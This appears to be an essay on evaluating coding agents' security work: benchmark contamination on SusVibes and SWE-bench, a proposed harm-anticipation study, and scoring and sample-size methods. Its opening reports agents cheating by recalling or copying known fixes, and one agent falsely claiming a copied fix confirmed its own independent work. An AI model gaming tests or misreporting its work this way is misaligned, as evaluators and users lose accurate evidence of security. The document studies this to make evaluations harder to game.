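In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) investigated how agents cheated on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes. In 137 of 182 confirmed cases, agents reproduced a fix from memory. In another six, they copied a corrected version left in the working files. One agent found and read a corrected copy of Mako, a tool for generating web pages. It wrote that the copy confirmed what it had worked out independently, but its record contained no earlier attempt. It then reproduced the code character for character.

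After Compagna corrected for cheating and for some grading errors, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved securely in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Some of the grading errors had wrongly passed solutions, and others had wrongly failed them. One solution had passed despite failing the only security test that mattered, because the grader allowed up to three failures regardless of which tests failed.

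Claude Fable 5 reproduced remembered fixes in 33 of 200 tasks (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). Its solution to a task from NumPy, a mathematics library, matched all 34 lines of the original fix. In another task, it added a comment with the vulnerability's official number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code. The instructions prohibited recovering existing fixes, but a model can't easily avoid using what it has learned.

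OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the fix or the wording of some tasks, and Gemini could do this when given only a task's ID. In Shen and colleagues' tests, about 25% of agents' repairs closely resembled the developers' own. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since a simple flaw may have one obvious fix.

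Contamination seems to matter less in some other tests. *RustMizan* (2026) tested whether four models could locate flaws in Rust programs. The researchers changed names and structure without changing what the code did, and the scores showed no clear sign of memorisation, though one model recalled official vulnerability numbers. *BenchChecker* (2026) cites other security benchmarks on which models did about as well on flaws made public after their training as on earlier ones.

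An agent can use memory without cheating. If it has learned from thousands of applications to check who owns a record, it is using experience, as an engineer would. But remembering which line NumPy's developers changed teaches it nothing that would help the clinic.

Evaluators can disguise old flaws. *RustMizan* does this with software that renames and restructures code and rejects any change that stops the code from compiling. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and altered the code around them. OpenAI recommends writing new tasks privately, protecting published ones with passwords, and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers filter a test out of training data. Evaluators should also remove corrected copies of the code from the working files and block access to the project's history.

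Endor Labs also uses traps. It keeps some tasks whose tests are so strict that even a good solution would normally fail unless it copied the original fix. Passing one of these tasks suggests cheating, and they don't count towards the main score.

### A study of harm anticipation

The most direct test would be to have agents predict the harms from applications they have just built, and then let other people attack those applications. It could work like this:

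1. People who work in clinics, schools, shops and similar places write 100 private requests for new applications. Each request describes the users, the data and the setting, but no dangers. Since the applications don't exist yet, there are no old fixes to remember.

2. An agent builds each application. Before writing any code, it lists the harms it expects, and the harness stores the list where the agent can't change it. For each harm, the agent states what would happen, who would suffer, how severe it would be and how likely it is. In a second set of builds, the harness doesn't ask for a list. Comparing the two sets would show whether the question itself makes agents more careful.

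3. The harness saves a final copy of the application. The agent then reviews its work in the same conversation and writes a second sealed list, which includes what it did about each harm. The first list measures foreseeing and the second mostly measures finding.

4. Three more reviewers examine every application: the same model in a new conversation, a different model, and a human expert. They get the same request, code and form to fill in, and nobody sees anyone else's list.

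5. A checklist provides a baseline. The evaluators write it before the study and apply it to every application without reading the code. An agent that can't beat it hasn't shown that it understands the particular application.

6. At least four attackers work separately on test copies with invented patients. They don't see any of the predictions. Nurses, receptionists and other likely users also try the application and report problems that involve no attacker. The evaluators record who found what, so that they can use capture-recapture.

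7. The evaluators repair the severe flaws, release the applications and collect incidents for a year. Because of those repairs, the incidents will mainly reveal harms that the attackers and users missed.

8. Two judges compare the predictions with everything that the attackers, users and incidents revealed. They don't know who made each prediction, and they test any that match nothing on the list.

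In step 8, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm if the agent has prevented the harm it predicted. If the clinic's agent expected patients to open each other's letters and added an ownership check, the attackers would find nothing. The judges can remove the check from a test copy and try again. If one patient can then open another's letter, the agent's prediction was correct.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) already proposes parts of this design for hospitals. They would record a doctor's diagnosis before the doctor sees a model's answer, then score both against a standard fixed in advance. The paper also recommends counting the cases that both get wrong, because two models can each be 90% accurate, but one may fail on the same patients as the doctor while the other catches the doctor's mistakes. For the same reason, the clinic would want to know which harms its human and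 AI reviewers both miss.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar small test. Models from four companies each reviewed a specification three times without access to the answer key. But the specification had only about 114 lines and five planted defects, too few to separate good reviewers from lucky ones. The models also hadn't built what they were reviewing.

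Comparing the second and third lists would show how much the conversation affects an agent's judgement of a whole application. The existing evidence that models are more lenient towards work in the same conversation comes from short exchanges. The author also knows things from building the application that a fresh reviewer doesn't. Giving some fresh reviewers the author's notes would help to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the conversation.

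### What to measure

The study should report five measures, because an agent can do well on any one of them and still predict harm poorly.

Severity-weighted recall gives more credit for naming the worst harms. The evaluators could give a critical harm 10 points, a high-severity one 5, a medium one 2 and a low one 1. Suppose the clinic's reference list has one critical harm, two high, three medium and four low, for a total of 30 points. An agent that names everything except the critical harm and one high-severity harm has an ordinary recall of 80% (8 of 10) but a weighted recall of 50% (15 of 30). The points are a matter of judgement, so the evaluators should fix them in advance and also report recall for critical harms alone.

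Precision should be the share of predicted harms that are real after the judges have tested the unmatched ones. Harms they can't test for, such as one that might take ten years to appear, belong in a separate category.

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If an agent assigns an 80% probability to each of many harms, about 80% of them should turn out to be real. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish real harms from ones that aren't. For each prediction, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the harm was real or 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

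For example, an agent might be asked whether each of 25 applications has broken access control. Sixteen of them (64%) do, the same rate Deng and colleagues found in live applications. The agent suspects 17 and is right about 14. It clears the other eight and is wrong about two.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every application | 0.25 |
| 64% for every application | 0.23 |
| 100% for the suspected applications, 0% for the rest | 0.20 |
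| 80% for the suspected applications, 20% for the rest | 0.16 |

The checklist baseline in the second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which applications to examine. The last two rows show the same guesses, but those stated with some doubt score better.

An agent could improve its score by choosing easy predictions, such as a 99% chance that somebody will forget a password. To prevent this, every reviewer should give probabilities for the same questions about each application, in addition to writing their own list. Asking reviewers how many harms they think they missed would also be useful. Briand and colleagues (2001) mention earlier research in which inspectors' own estimates of how much they had found were about right on average, but this may not hold for agents.

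Measuring stability requires repeated reviews of the same application. A reviewer that finds six of ten severe harms in each of three runs might find the same six every time or a different six. The average recall is the same, but in the second case another run is more likely to find new harms. According to Chang and Zhang, if the runs are interchangeable, another run will add, on average, no more than the number of harms that only one run found, divided by the number of runs. If nine harms appeared in only one of three runs, a fourth should add at most three on average.

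Finally, when an agent names real, severe harms, evaluators need to measure the share it then acts on. Deng and colleagues reported acknowledged risks only for flawed builds, but evaluators need to include safe builds too. The share means little without recall, the proportion of all real, severe harms that the agent names, because an agent could score 100% by naming one harm and fixing it. An agent that names 60% of severe harms and acts on half of those has dealt with only 30% through foresight.

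### How many runs are enough

Small improvements take an enormous number of runs to detect. When Deng and colleagues told agents to review their changes, the rate at which known flaws returned fell from 25.7% (54 of 210 runs) to 23.8% (50 of 210). To find out whether a difference like that is real, a researcher can estimate the number of runs needed for each version:

runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

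Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% risk of a false positive, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With these rates, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.191 + 0.181) / 0.01905², or about 8,000 runs per version. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Flaw rate falls from 25.7% to | Independent runs per version |
|---|---|
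| 23.8% | about 8,000 |
| 20.0% | about 840 |
| 11.0% | about 100 |

The last row is the effect of asking for code that was "ready for production", which 210 runs were enough to detect.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of the same task aren't. Deng and colleagues ran each task three times per version. If the flaw had been equally likely in every run, about 57% of these sets of three would have had mixed results, but only 22% did, because the flaw appeared nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others. After a standard correction for this clustering, 210 runs estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 94 independent runs would. Adding new tasks therefore improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones.

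Testing both versions on the same tasks, as Deng and colleagues did, reduces the number of runs needed because a hard task then counts equally against each version. It would cut 8,000 runs per version to about 3,200 in the best case, where the instruction helps by about the same amount on every task. Shen and colleagues allowed at most $5 per task in one of their tests. At that limit, running both versions would still cost up to $32,000, not counting the cost of checking the results for flaws. A large company might consider that worthwhile, because even a small improvement could affect many people. Lovable, for example, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

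The study of 100 applications should aim to detect larger differences. If its applications have as many vulnerabilities on average as those Deng and colleagues audited, they will contain about 590, including about 390 of critical or high severity. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% recall takes about 350 independent flaws per reviewer. Flaws in the same application aren't fully independent, but all the reviewers would be looking for the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. So the study could probably show whether a fresh reviewer finds substantially more of the severe flaws than the author does, but not whether it finds 2% more.
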